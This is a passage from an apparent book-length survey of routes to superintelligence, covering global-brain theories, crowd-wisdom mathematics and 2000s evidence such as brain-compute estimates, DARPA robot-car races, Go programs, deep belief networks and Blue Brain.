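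1. When someone visits two pages within a short time, the system strengthens the link between them, or creates one.
2. Each page shows only the suggested links that are strong enough, so links that nobody uses disappear.
3. A program starts from pages its user likes and follows the strongest links outward. It can find a relevant page that contains none of the user's search words.

Online shops already used a simpler version of this to recommend books, and recommendation systems later spread across most of the Web, making things much easier to find. But these systems only learn which items people look at together, which is much less than reasoning about them.

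In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from the 1990s, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expected the Web to become a mind in a much fuller sense. No single computer could match a brain, but he thought all the computers on the Web together might. A page carrying program code would act like a cluster of neurons, and a link like a connection between clusters. The network would also stay up to date as people replaced their computers. By contrast, a machine begun in 1996 with 100,000 of the best chips would have only the power of 25,000 of the best chips by the time it was finished in 1999, because chips doubled in speed every 18 months.

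Goertzel didn't think size was enough. He thought connecting clever programs at random wouldn't produce a mind, just as connecting bits of cortex at random wouldn't produce a brain. By 2002 he was writing that the Internet had all the computing power it needed and that engineers only had to learn how to organize it, in passages collected in organism.earth's *creating internet intelligence*. Webmind, the company he had founded to build such a system, had closed in 2001.

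He expected the Web mind to begin separate from people, who would talk to it through their computers, and to absorb them later. In the first phase it would be a machine intelligence running in many places, so only the second phase belongs to the Internet route.

### Would the network have to be conscious?

Calling humanity and its network a superhuman intelligence could mean that the combination is conscious, that it acts as one agent, or only that it solves problems no single person could. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

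Consciousness is the hardest property to establish in a network of people. In the 2008 IEEE Spectrum report, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi argued that a conscious system must be a single integrated whole with a large number of possible states. A camera sensor with a million light detectors has an enormous number of possible states, one for each image it can record, but it is not integrated because each detector works independently. Cutting the sensor into pieces would not change how the detectors work, whereas cutting the links between parts of a brain greatly changes how those parts work.

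People on a network affect each other, but far less than the parts of one brain do. In later versions of his integrated information theory, Tononi added that when two systems overlap, only the more integrated one is conscious. A society would therefore have to become more integrated than its members' brains to be conscious, and its consciousness would then replace theirs.

By contrast, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if consciousness comes from matter organized in the right way, then the United States is probably conscious. Its members exchange huge amounts of information, and the country as a whole monitors itself and responds to threats. He found no principled reason why the parts of a mind must be close together inside one skull.

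No accepted test would settle this question, and attempts to find direct signs have been weak. In *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly discussed a 2002 study of about 300 million Internet packets. About 5 percent of the malformed packets had no known cause, and Kelly suggested that the network might have created some of them itself. Unexplained errors are common in any large system, so this is hardly evidence of a mind.

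Fortunately, the superhuman threshold concerns performance, so a network could cross it without being conscious.

### Does the network act as one agent?

An agent has goals, forms beliefs and acts on them fairly consistently. Heylighen denied that the global brain was an agent in its own right. Principia Cybernetica Web compares it to a market, which responds to what people want but has no wishes of its own, and adds that it would cease to exist if people stopped using it. In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), Heylighen asked instead whether it is useful to treat society as if it were an organism. He thought human society was closer to a sponge or a slime mold, whose cells can also survive alone, than to an ant colony. His later history, *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, calls the global brain a metaphor.

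There is also a logical obstacle. Suppose three engineers must decide whether a bridge is safe, which requires both sound steel and sound foundations.

| | Is the steel sound? | Are the foundations sound? | Is the bridge safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer B | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each engineer is consistent, but the majority believes that both parts are sound and that the bridge is unsafe. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that any voting method that treats all members alike and all questions alike will produce such contradictions for some combinations of opinions.

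A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of those conditions. The engineers could vote only on the steel and the foundations and then accept whatever conclusion follows from those votes. List and Pettit concluded that well-organized groups, such as courts and companies, can be real agents. The Internet as a whole has no procedure for reconciling what its billions of users believe, so it is a much worse candidate for being an agent than an ordinary company.

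### Bostrom on an Internet that wakes up

In his 2014 book, Bostrom asked whether the Internet could become "a virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect". He suggested that over many years, people would build better search methods, more capable software agents and better rules for how the agents interact. The Web might then have everything it needed for superintelligence except one part, and adding that part could set off very rapid growth. This scenario does not require machine intelligence to appear by accident, which is unlikely given how hard skilled engineers find it to build.

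He observed that this scenario turns into the machine route, because the intelligence would come from the software, while the network's users would supply only data and improvements. There was no sign of such a mind in the 2000s either. In the IEEE Spectrum report, the roboticist Rodney Brooks described asking Peter Norvig of Google, in 2007, whether the company had noticed any unexpected behavior emerging from its vast network of computers, and learning that it had not.

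### How much can pooling add?

Even if the network is neither conscious nor a single agent, it could still solve problems that no person can. The best-known mathematical reason to expect this is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 result about majority votes between two options, one of them correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and the voters judge independently, larger groups are more often right, and the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows.

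Take 101 voters who are each right 55 percent of the time. The majority is correct if at least 51 of them are, so its accuracy is the sum of the chances of exactly 51 correct votes, exactly 52, and so on:

P = Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 51 to 101

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people vote independently and each is right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. On average 55.6 voters are right, with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority is wrong only when the number of correct votes falls at least about one standard deviation below average. With 1,001 voters, the majority is right 99.9 percent of the time. The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 45 percent of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right just 16 percent of the time.

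Independence is the weak point, because people learn from the same teachers, newspapers and websites. The effect is easiest to see with averages. Suppose *n* people estimate a quantity. Each person's error has a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. Adding up the errors gives a total with variance *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ², where the second term comes from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

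σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

As the crowd grows, (1 − ρ)/*n* shrinks toward zero but ρ stays the same. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this limit for panels of AI judges and expresses it as the number of independent judges who would be equally accurate, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.2, the average of a billion people's estimates is no more accurate than the average of five independent ones.

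*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that votes behave differently from estimates. Suppose everybody copies the same person on one question in five and judges independently on the rest. Any two votes then have a correlation of 0.2, as in the example of the estimates. In the table, each voter is right 55 percent of the time.

| Size of group | Correct majority, independent votes | Correct majority, copying on one question in five | Equivalent number of independent estimates, ρ = 0.2 |
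|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 1 |
| 3 | 57.5% | 57.0% | 2.1 |
| 101 | 84.4% | 78.5% | 4.8 |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 90.9% | 5.0 |
| No limit | 100% | 91.0% | 5 |

Five independent voters would be right only 59 percent of the time, so the large crowd that copies answers is much more accurate than one would expect from its "equivalent number" of five. But its accuracy still can't exceed 91 percent, because nothing corrects the copied answers.

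More realistic versions of Condorcet's theorem lead to a similar conclusion. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced the assumption of independence and proved that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". Their *Jury Theorems* (2016) describes a tension between Condorcet's two assumptions. If voters have all read the same misleading report, we can treat them as independent only by taking the report as given. But given that report, each voter may be more likely to be wrong than right, in which case a bigger crowd is more likely to reach the wrong answer.

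People can also share a bias. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) allows for estimates that are both correlated and wrong on average. If everyone guesses 10 percent too high, the crowd's estimate will also be 10 percent too high.

Real forecasts suggest that these limits matter. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) examined economic predictions collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Simulated crowds of unbiased forecasters beat most of their members almost every time, but the real crowd had only a moderate advantage. The real crowd's error tended to be larger when its members disagreed more.

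The Internet makes crowds larger, but it may also make people's errors more correlated by showing more of them the same material. If the correlation between errors is 0.1, a crowd's average can be no more accurate than the average of ten independent estimates, however many people join. At 0.2, the limit falls to five. Pooling also only combines answers that people already have, so someone has to think of a proof before a majority vote can choose it.

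### Do groups have a general intelligence?

A superhuman group would need to be good at many kinds of work. In *Science* in 2010, Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and three colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five and reported that groups have a general ability, much as individuals do.

In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgments and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43 percent of the variation in scores, about as much as general intelligence does in tests of individuals.

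Each group then played checkers against a computer. A group's *c* score correlated with its result at 0.52. The correlations for the members' average intelligence (0.19) and the most intelligent member's intelligence (0.27) were not statistically significant. A second study, of 152 groups, used a building-design task instead of checkers and had similar results. Groups scored higher on *c* when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and lower when a few people did most of the talking.

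Critics have challenged almost every part of this research. In three studies with 312 people, published in 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that members' IQs explained about 80 percent of the differences between groups. Turn-taking and the number of women, which Woolley's team had linked to *c*, made no difference. That same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalyzed earlier data and argued that some groups may have made little effort on every task, which would create a general factor without any general ability. Results for online groups conflict. David Engel and colleagues found the factor in groups that could communicate only by text chat, but Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis did not find it in the online groups they studied.

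In 2021 a team that included Woolley combined 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for *c*, and found that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. Luke Rowe, John Hattie and Robert Hester were more cautious in another meta-analysis that year. Across 857 groups, *c* correlated with performance on a separate task at 0.26, explaining about 7 percent of the variation. Most of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably.

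Some general group ability probably exists, but it is a weaker predictor than the first study suggested. Like IQ, *c* only ranks groups against each other. The researchers didn't compare their best groups with the ablest individuals in each field, so even a very high score would be little evidence that a group had passed the superhuman threshold.

### Communication and the supply of people

Members of a group have to spend time finding out what the others have done. A person reading 240 words a minute can read about 115,000 words in eight hours. If a thousand members each write 200 words a day, nobody can read all 200,000, and the group needs summaries, subgroups or a search system. Each of these may leave out a detail that somebody needs.

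Computers can reduce these difficulties. When people brainstorm aloud, they usually produce fewer ideas than the same number working alone, partly because only one can speak at a time. In 1993 Alan Dennis and Joseph Valacich had people type their ideas into a shared system instead. Groups of 12 then produced more ideas than 12 people working separately, although groups of six had no such advantage. Typing removes the wait to speak, but people still need time to read and think. Heylighen therefore expected attention to remain scarce, and wanted the global brain to choose what each person sees.

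A network could also grow by adding people, but Vinge (2010) noted that the human side can't exceed a few billion however good the networks become, and that the machine side has far more room to grow. About 2 billion people were online when he wrote that. By 2025 there were about 6 billion, according to the International Telecommunication Union. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, so even if everyone joined, the number of people online would be only about 70 percent higher than in 2025.

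Better tools could still help each person contribute more, but more and more of the improvement would come from the machines, as with the extra layer of cortex that Brin imagined.

### Vinge's forecast for 2013 to 2019

In notes for a talk in 2012, Vinge called networks of people the path that was "most obviously a big win". He imagined groups with constant help from computers. Personal software would catch errors in its user's intuition, and anyone with a practical question would automatically get an answer based on worldwide statistics. Vinge argued that this would make the public "the most powerful intellectual player of 2013-2019", rather than suppress human intelligence as some people might think.

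The public had some successes in those years. From 2014 the investigative group Bellingcat used photographs and videos that people posted online to trace the missile launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine. It linked the launcher to a particular Russian brigade, and the official investigators reached the same conclusion in 2018.

Online groups have also failed badly. After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, Reddit users searched photographs for suspects and wrongly accused several people, including a missing student. In 2018 Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral reported that, across about 126,000 chains of shared news on Twitter, people were 70 percent more likely to pass on false stories than true ones. Vinge had listed misinformation among the weaknesses of group minds, but he expected broad, good-natured groups to have an edge over people who wanted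 to wreck things.

The period's most impressive intellectual work came mainly from organized institutions. About a thousand scientists shared credit for the first detection of gravitational waves, announced in 2016, the same year a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players. The scientists worked through a network, but they were trained specialists with shared instruments and clear responsibilities, not members of the public.

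The forecast failed, at least for those years. One defense of it is that the tools Vinge had in mind didn't exist yet. Software that could discuss almost any personal question reached the public only with chatbots such as ChatGPT, released in November 2022. This suggests that his timing was worse than his general idea, but also that the idea depended on progress in machine intelligence.

### Has civilization already crossed the threshold?

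Humanity already does things no individual could. In 2015 physicists published a measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in a paper with 5,154 authors. No one person could have designed the accelerator, built the detectors and analyzed the data in a lifetime. If doing such things is enough to count as a superhuman intelligence, civilization was one long before the Internet.

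The statistician Cosma Shalizi made a similar argument in 2010. He said the singularity was the Industrial Revolution, which was over by 1918, and that it left behind markets and bureaucracies that calculate constantly but aren't intelligent in the way people are. A writer for The New Atlantis admired the argument but replied that if a singularity can happen unnoticed, or people can debate whether it happened, it can't be the one its believers hope for.

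Vinge expected such a dispute. In the IEEE Spectrum report, he wrote that the Internet scenario might leave no explicit evidence of a superhuman player. A machine that outperformed every scientist would be easy to identify, but when a network of people makes a discovery, each step usually has a human author whom skeptics can credit instead.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether humanity as a whole is compared with its ablest individuals. Humanity includes the best mathematician and the best novelist, so it can always match them by leaving them to work alone. To outperform them, it has to gain something by combining people, and often it doesn't. A committee, for example, would probably make the novelist's work worse. The ablest individuals also owe their education and tools to the same civilization, so it isn't clear what a person without its help would be like.

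In 1998 Bostrom didn't count groups such as the scientific community as superintelligences because they aren't single intellects. But his 2014 definition, given in EA Forum's *collective superintelligence*, includes a system of many smaller intellects if its performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". "Current" refers to the early twenty-first century, so today's civilization can't qualify, although Bostrom allowed that it might seem close to superintelligent compared with people in the Stone Age.

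Requiring a group to beat the whole of present-day civilization by a wide margin avoids the conclusion that groups passed the threshold long ago, but it sets a harder standard for them than for machines, which have to beat only the best humans. A fairer test would cover many fields that the network had not chosen, and would give the network and the best individual in each field the same new problems and the same amount of time. It would also have to account for the help each side got from machines, since otherwise a group could pass mainly by using better software.

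## What evidence did machine intelligence have in the 2000s?

By 2009, advocates of machine intelligence could cite supercomputers that matched some estimates of the brain's processing power, and programs that drove cars and solved a board game. A few researchers had also found better ways to train artificial neural networks, work that turned out to matter most even though it attracted the least attention at the time.

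### How much computing does a brain do?

Nobody can measure a brain's processing speed directly, so *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, a part of the brain whose job computers could already do. The retina is the tissue at the back of the eye, and it detects edges and movement before the signal travels further.

1. The retina makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second.
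2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The last step is the most doubtful because it scales by volume. By Moravec's figures, the brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would give 10¹² instructions a second, a hundred times less than his estimate. He checked the estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it did the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, or a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply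 a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate evidence for that fraction, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

Bostrom made a second estimate of the brain's computing power in 1998 by counting signals. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, which gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and rounded this to 10¹⁷. He considered this close to the maximum, because neurons often fire in large groups that repeat the same message. He considered Moravec's figure roughly the minimum.

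One can turn such an estimate into a date by dividing the speed needed by the speed available and counting the doublings required to close the gap. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Moravec was more interested in cheap machines, because nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar computer for work that any person can do. The computers available to individual AI projects in 1998 ran at about 5 × 10⁸ instructions a second.

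| Type of computer | Speed needed | Doublings needed | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if speed doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer | 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 |
| Fastest supercomputer | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 |
| Typical AI project's computer | 10¹⁴ | 17.6 | 2016 | 2024 |

Bostrom's published ranges were almost the same, 2004 to 2008 and 2015 to 2024, and Moravec expected cheap machines of this power in the 2020s. These were good forecasts. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second by October 2005, and the fastest supercomputer passed 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. By the early 2020s, a graphics card costing around $1,000 could do roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second at the low precision neural networks use.

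### Why fast hardware was not enough

The Blue Gene/L supercomputer suggested that AI lacked more than hardware. It was more than twice as fast as Moravec's estimate for the brain, yet Bostrom observed in 2005 that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Faster hardware runs a program more quickly but doesn't give it new abilities. Deep Blue looked about 14 half-moves ahead on average, and a thousandfold increase in speed would have added perhaps four more, but it would not have enabled the program to read a newspaper.

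Moravec replied that AI had never been tested on powerful enough computers. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times as powerful for the same money, but AI researchers moved to ever cheaper machines, so their programs still ran at about a million instructions a second. From 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, and programs soon began to read print and recognize speech. In *Ripples and Puddles* he conceded that someone might believe existing hardware was enough for reasoning, but he called it preposterous to believe the same of seeing and hearing, which involve megabytes of raw data every second.

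The economist Robin Hanson challenged this account of the history in an exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998). If progress depends on the computing power of the typical researcher, he asked, why not fire most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest? The question is fair, because a few groups with very large machines could have tested the theory decades early. The history is good evidence that AI needed more computing power, but it doesn't show that power was the only thing missing.

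Bostrom expected the missing software to come from neuroscience. If researchers learned the brain's learning rules and the rough layout of a newborn's cortex, they could build a simplified version and let it learn from cameras and microphones. His "wild guess" was that they would know enough by about 2012. He doubted that backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, could be used instead, because training times seemed to rise steeply beyond a few thousand neurons. He was wrong about that, since nearly all large AI models are now trained with backpropagation. He also expected that simple, standardized units could replace the brain's complicated neurons, and this has held up well.

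### Three driverless car races

The most visible progress of the decade came from contests run by DARPA. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross the Mojave Desert without a driver. DARPA's *Grand Challenge* records that none of the 15 finalists completed the route, and the best covered little more than 7 miles.

Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. A total of 195 teams had entered (DARPA, 2014). Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, averaging 19 miles an hour. Its lasers could detect safe ground only nearby, so its software learned what that ground looked like on camera and searched for similar ground farther ahead.

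The 2007 contest added traffic. Its course ran about 60 miles through what NREC's *Urban Challenge* describes as a mock urban area at a training facility in California. Six of the 11 vehicles finished. Carnegie Mellon University's Boss won, averaging about 14 miles an hour and beating Stanford by some 20 minutes, according to The Engineer's *Boss wins the race*. Urmson, Baker and colleagues explain that Boss continually updated a model of its surroundings and used it to plan its route and movements.

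Critics called the robot cars' driving ability narrow because it did not carry over to other tasks, or even to ordinary driving. DARPA gave the teams a digital map, and the course had no pedestrians or traffic lights. MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007) describes how MIT's car came up behind Cornell's, which had stopped in the road, and classified it as a stationary object. A human driver would have expected a stopped car to move. As MIT's car pulled back in front after passing, Cornell's started up again and hit it.

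The races were good evidence that machine perception was improving fast, but they were not much help in predicting when driverless cars would be ready. Members of the public couldn't hail a driverless taxi until 13 years later, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

### Checkers and Go

In July 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had solved checkers, proving that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Their program Chinook had outplayed the best humans since 1994, but the solution was a stronger result because it proved that no opponent could ever beat the program.

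Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, far too many to examine individually. Schaeffer's team first worked backward from the end of the game and found the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer. They then searched forward from the start until enough lines of play reached those positions to settle the result of the whole game. This required examining about 10¹⁴ positions, or one in five million. The computation had run on and off since 1989.

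The method requires exact rules and a fairly small game. Chess is too large, with more than 10⁴⁰ positions, and most problems outside games have no complete list of legal moves. The result was a permanent achievement, but it was almost no evidence of how soon machines would match people at other work.

The advance in Go was more useful. A Go player often has 200 or more legal moves, and nobody had found a quick formula for judging who was ahead, which chess programs rely on. In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which replaces the formula with random play. The program finishes the game thousands of times with mostly random moves and records how often each opening move leads to a win. It then has to divide its time between moves that have done well and moves it has barely tried. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a rule for this the same year, which in simplified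 form picks the move with the highest value of

*w*/*n* + √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *w* is the number of wins with the move, *n* the number of games that tried it, and *N* the total number of games. Suppose that after 100 games one move has won 48 of its 80 games and another has won 10 of its 20. The first scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and the second 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the program tries the second move next, even though it has won a smaller share of its games.

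In August 2008 the program MoGo, running on 800 processor cores, beat the professional Kim Myungwan on a full-sized board. But it started with a nine-stone handicap, the kind of advantage a strong player gives a beginner, and it could only play Go. Its search method was much more general, since it needs only a way to simulate what happens next. DeepMind's winning Go program of 2016 combined this method with neural networks.

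### Translation by counting

Earlier translation programs mostly followed rules written by linguists. Statistical systems learned from texts that people had already translated, such as United Nations documents. To translate an Arabic sentence, a system looked for the English sentence that maximized

P(English) × P(Arabic given English)

The first factor measures how natural the English is, and the second measures how well the two sentences correspond. Researchers needed the translated texts to estimate the second, but they could estimate the first from any English text, which was far more plentiful. Google launched a statistical Arabic–English service in 2006. The next year Thorsten Brants and his colleagues at Google trained models of English on up to two trillion words, and found that translations kept improving as they added text.

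These models counted sequences of at most five words, so they couldn't relate words that were far apart in a sentence, and they had no knowledge of the things the words described. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had illustrated why such knowledge matters with the sentence "The box was in the pen". A translator has to realize that the pen is an enclosure for a child, because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A model that counted word sequences could translate such a sentence correctly only by luck or because a similar one had appeared in its data.

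People therefore had good reason to call the systems narrow. Even so, the systems provided some of the decade's most informative evidence, because they showed that text prediction could keep improving with more data and computing, without new rules from experts. Later language models used much better networks for the same basic task of predicting words, and their abilities extended well beyond translation.

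### Training networks with many layers

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the signals from the layer below by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes the result on. Backpropagation compares the network's output with the correct one, then works backward through the layers to calculate how each weight should change.

In the 2000s, backpropagation worked poorly for networks with many layers. As a correction passed back through each layer, it was multiplied by the slope of each unit's response, which was at most 0.25 for the usual type of unit. Unless large weights made up for it, five layers reduced a correction to less than a thousandth of its size, so the lowest layers hardly learned.

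In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh, at the University of Toronto and the National University of Singapore, avoided the problem by training a neural network one layer at a time. They called the result a deep belief network.

1. Show the bottom layer many images without telling it what they are, and adjust its weights until the layer above can roughly reproduce the images.
2. Keep those weights fixed, and treat the activity of the second layer as the data for training the third.
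3. Repeat for each further layer, so that higher layers respond to more complicated patterns.
4. Add the correct labels at the top and adjust all the layers together.

"A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets" (2006) describes a neural network that misread 1.25 percent of 10,000 test images from a standard set of handwritten digits. A support vector machine, the most popular rival method, misread about 1.4 percent, a difference of about 15 images.

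Three years later Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford University trained such networks on graphics processors. These chips, designed for video games, perform the same simple operation on many numbers at once. They suit neural networks because training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The main difficulty was the slow transfer of data to and from the chip's card, so the team kept the weights in the card's own memory. Training ran up to 70 times as fast as on an ordinary processor, and a network with 100 million weights took about a day instead of several weeks.

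Few people outside the field thought either result was important. Fifteen digits in 10,000 did not look like much of a step toward general intelligence, and a faster way to train an unfashionable kind of model was easy to dismiss as engineering. Neural networks had disappointed researchers in the 1990s, and support vector machines had better mathematical guarantees. Most collections of labeled images were also too small to show what a large network could do.

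In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland trained a network with ordinary backpropagation on a graphics card, using many slightly distorted copies of the training images, and it misread only 0.35 percent of the same digits. Many enthusiasts had thought that training layer by layer was the essential discovery, but speed and data had solved most of the problem. The 2006 work was still important because it led more researchers to try deep networks again. Backpropagation, graphics processors and large datasets together produced the breakthrough in image recognition in 2012.

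### Blue Brain and the cat

Whole brain emulation offered a possible way around the software problem, since an accurate enough copy of a brain should do whatever the original does. The best-known attempt to simulate brain tissue was the Blue Brain project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram launched with IBM in Lausanne in 2005. *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008) describes a machine with 2,000 chips simulating 10,000 neurons and about 30 million connections from the cortex of a two-week-old rat. The program divided each neuron into about 400 compartments and calculated the chemistry in each one. Published measurements were too inconsistent to use, so the team built a robot that recorded from cells day and night.

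Markram told Lehrer that a complete rat brain should follow within two years and that he could model a human brain in ten years or less. "Now we just have to scale it up," he said. The machine performed 22.8 trillion operations a second. But at the same rate per neuron, a human brain's 100 billion neurons would need about 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second, nearly a million times as many as the fastest supercomputer managed in 2005. Markram estimated that the electricity would cost about $3 billion a year with existing chips.

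The simulated neurons fired together in patterns like those in real tissue. That was a genuine result in neuroscience, but the model didn't see, remember or decide anything, so Lehrer was too generous when he wrote that the project had mostly proved its skeptics wrong.

In November 2009 a team led by IBM's Dharmendra Modha announced a much larger simulation. Vu's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (2009) reports that it had a billion neurons and 10 trillion connections, more than a cat's cortex, and ran on 147,456 processors. According to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009), Markram called it a hoax, objecting that its neurons were single points with no branches and only the simplest equations. Modha had already said that the simulation was less capable than a cat's brain, and according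 to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he kept correcting journalists, telling them it was "cat-scale".

The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski, who had predicted that Blue Brain was "bound to fail", compared the two projects in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* Modha's neurons might leave out something essential, while Markram's included almost endless details, many of them unknown. Both simulations ran much slower than real time, although Vu had called IBM's "near real-time". Neither had senses or a body to control, and their activity resembled sleep or epilepsy more than a cat's behavior.

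For the machine route, this last point matters more than whether "hoax" was fair. IBM had shown it could spread a huge simulation efficiently over many processors. But the number of neurons and connections measures only size, and without the right connection strengths, a billion simulated neurons can do less than an insect. Later AI models achieved far more with units even simpler than Modha's, because training had set their connection strengths to useful values.

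Markram's ten years passed without a model of a human brain. Blue Brain closed in 2024, having modeled 70 million neurons, according to the Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources*. A mouse has about that many. The project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* says the models represent average mouse tissue, not the brain of any particular animal.

### What copying a brain would take

Sandberg and Bostrom gave a more careful account of the task in a 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, based on a workshop in Oxford the year before. An emulation would need three capabilities:

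- Scanning: researchers would preserve a brain, slice it and image every piece. The workshop's consensus was that each point in the image should measure 5 × 5 × 50 nanometers, which works out to about 10²¹ points for a human brain.
- Translation: software would have to trace every neuron through the slices, find its connections and work out from its appearance how it behaves.
- Simulation: a computer would need enough memory and speed to run the resulting model, along with a simulated body and surroundings.

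Emulating a brain would require understanding how its parts affect each other, but not how the whole brain produces thought. This would work only if details below some level make no important difference. Most participants expected that level to lie somewhere between simple firing neurons and the chemistry inside them, and the choice of level makes an enormous difference to the computing required.

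| What the model includes | Operations per second | Earliest date on a $1 million computer |
|---|---|---|
| Firing neurons and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |

These dates are for hardware alone. The earlier ones assume that prices fall as fast as they had for supercomputers, and the later ones assume the slower trend for ordinary computers.

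Sandberg and Bostrom saw an advantage in brain emulation's well-defined goal, whereas AI had no clear measure of how far away success was. They were right, but a well-defined goal can still be very far away. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that in 2009 nobody could simulate even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues came close, using a wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain and very simple model neurons to predict which cells respond to sugar and trigger feeding. In 2025 another large team published the wiring of one cubic millimeter of mouse brain; a human brain has well over a million times that volume. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap remains a good guide to what emulation requires, but brain simulation in the 2000s was poor evidence about when machine intelligence would arrive.

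### The skeptics' case

In the 2008 IEEE Spectrum report, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that sheer processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Horgan wrote in his article that simulated brains faced the same problem as memory implants, because nobody knew the neural code, the way patterns of firing carry information.

How much information a neuron's pulses can carry depends on how they encode it. Suppose a neuron fires ten times in a tenth of a second. If only the number of pulses matters, it has sent one of perhaps a dozen possible messages. If their timing matters to the nearest thousandth of a second, there are 100 time slots and about 17 trillion ways to place ten pulses in them. Markram's experiments suggested that timing matters, because delaying a neuron by a few milliseconds disrupted everything that followed. He told Lehrer that he couldn't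 make sense of a circuit of just two neurons. James Olds, who directed a neuroscience institute at George Mason University, told IEEE Spectrum that the field still needed its Einstein, because nobody knew which part of the brain a model had to reproduce to produce thought.

Pinker's point was correct, as Blue Gene/L had already shown. The argument from the neural code was also a strong reason to doubt that anyone would copy a brain soon. It was a much weaker objection to the machine route as a whole, because a network that learns from examples develops its own internal code, so engineers never had to supply one. They still understand only part of what their networks have learned.

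### What AI researchers thought

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel in 2008 to consider the long-term effects of AI, including Good's intelligence explosion. The panel met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the interim report published that August, described overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. The panel wanted researchers to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely. Some members still recommended work to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different versions of it, and research on verifying how complex systems behave had broad support.

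The panel's expertise makes its view worth taking seriously. According to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, the members included Ng, whose team was running neural networks on graphics processors that same year, and Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team that built Stanley. But Horvitz and Selman gave no probabilities or dates, and they didn't explain why an explosion was unlikely. They did mention that AI researchers found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing, which described the previous few decades reasonably well but didn't predict the next decade.

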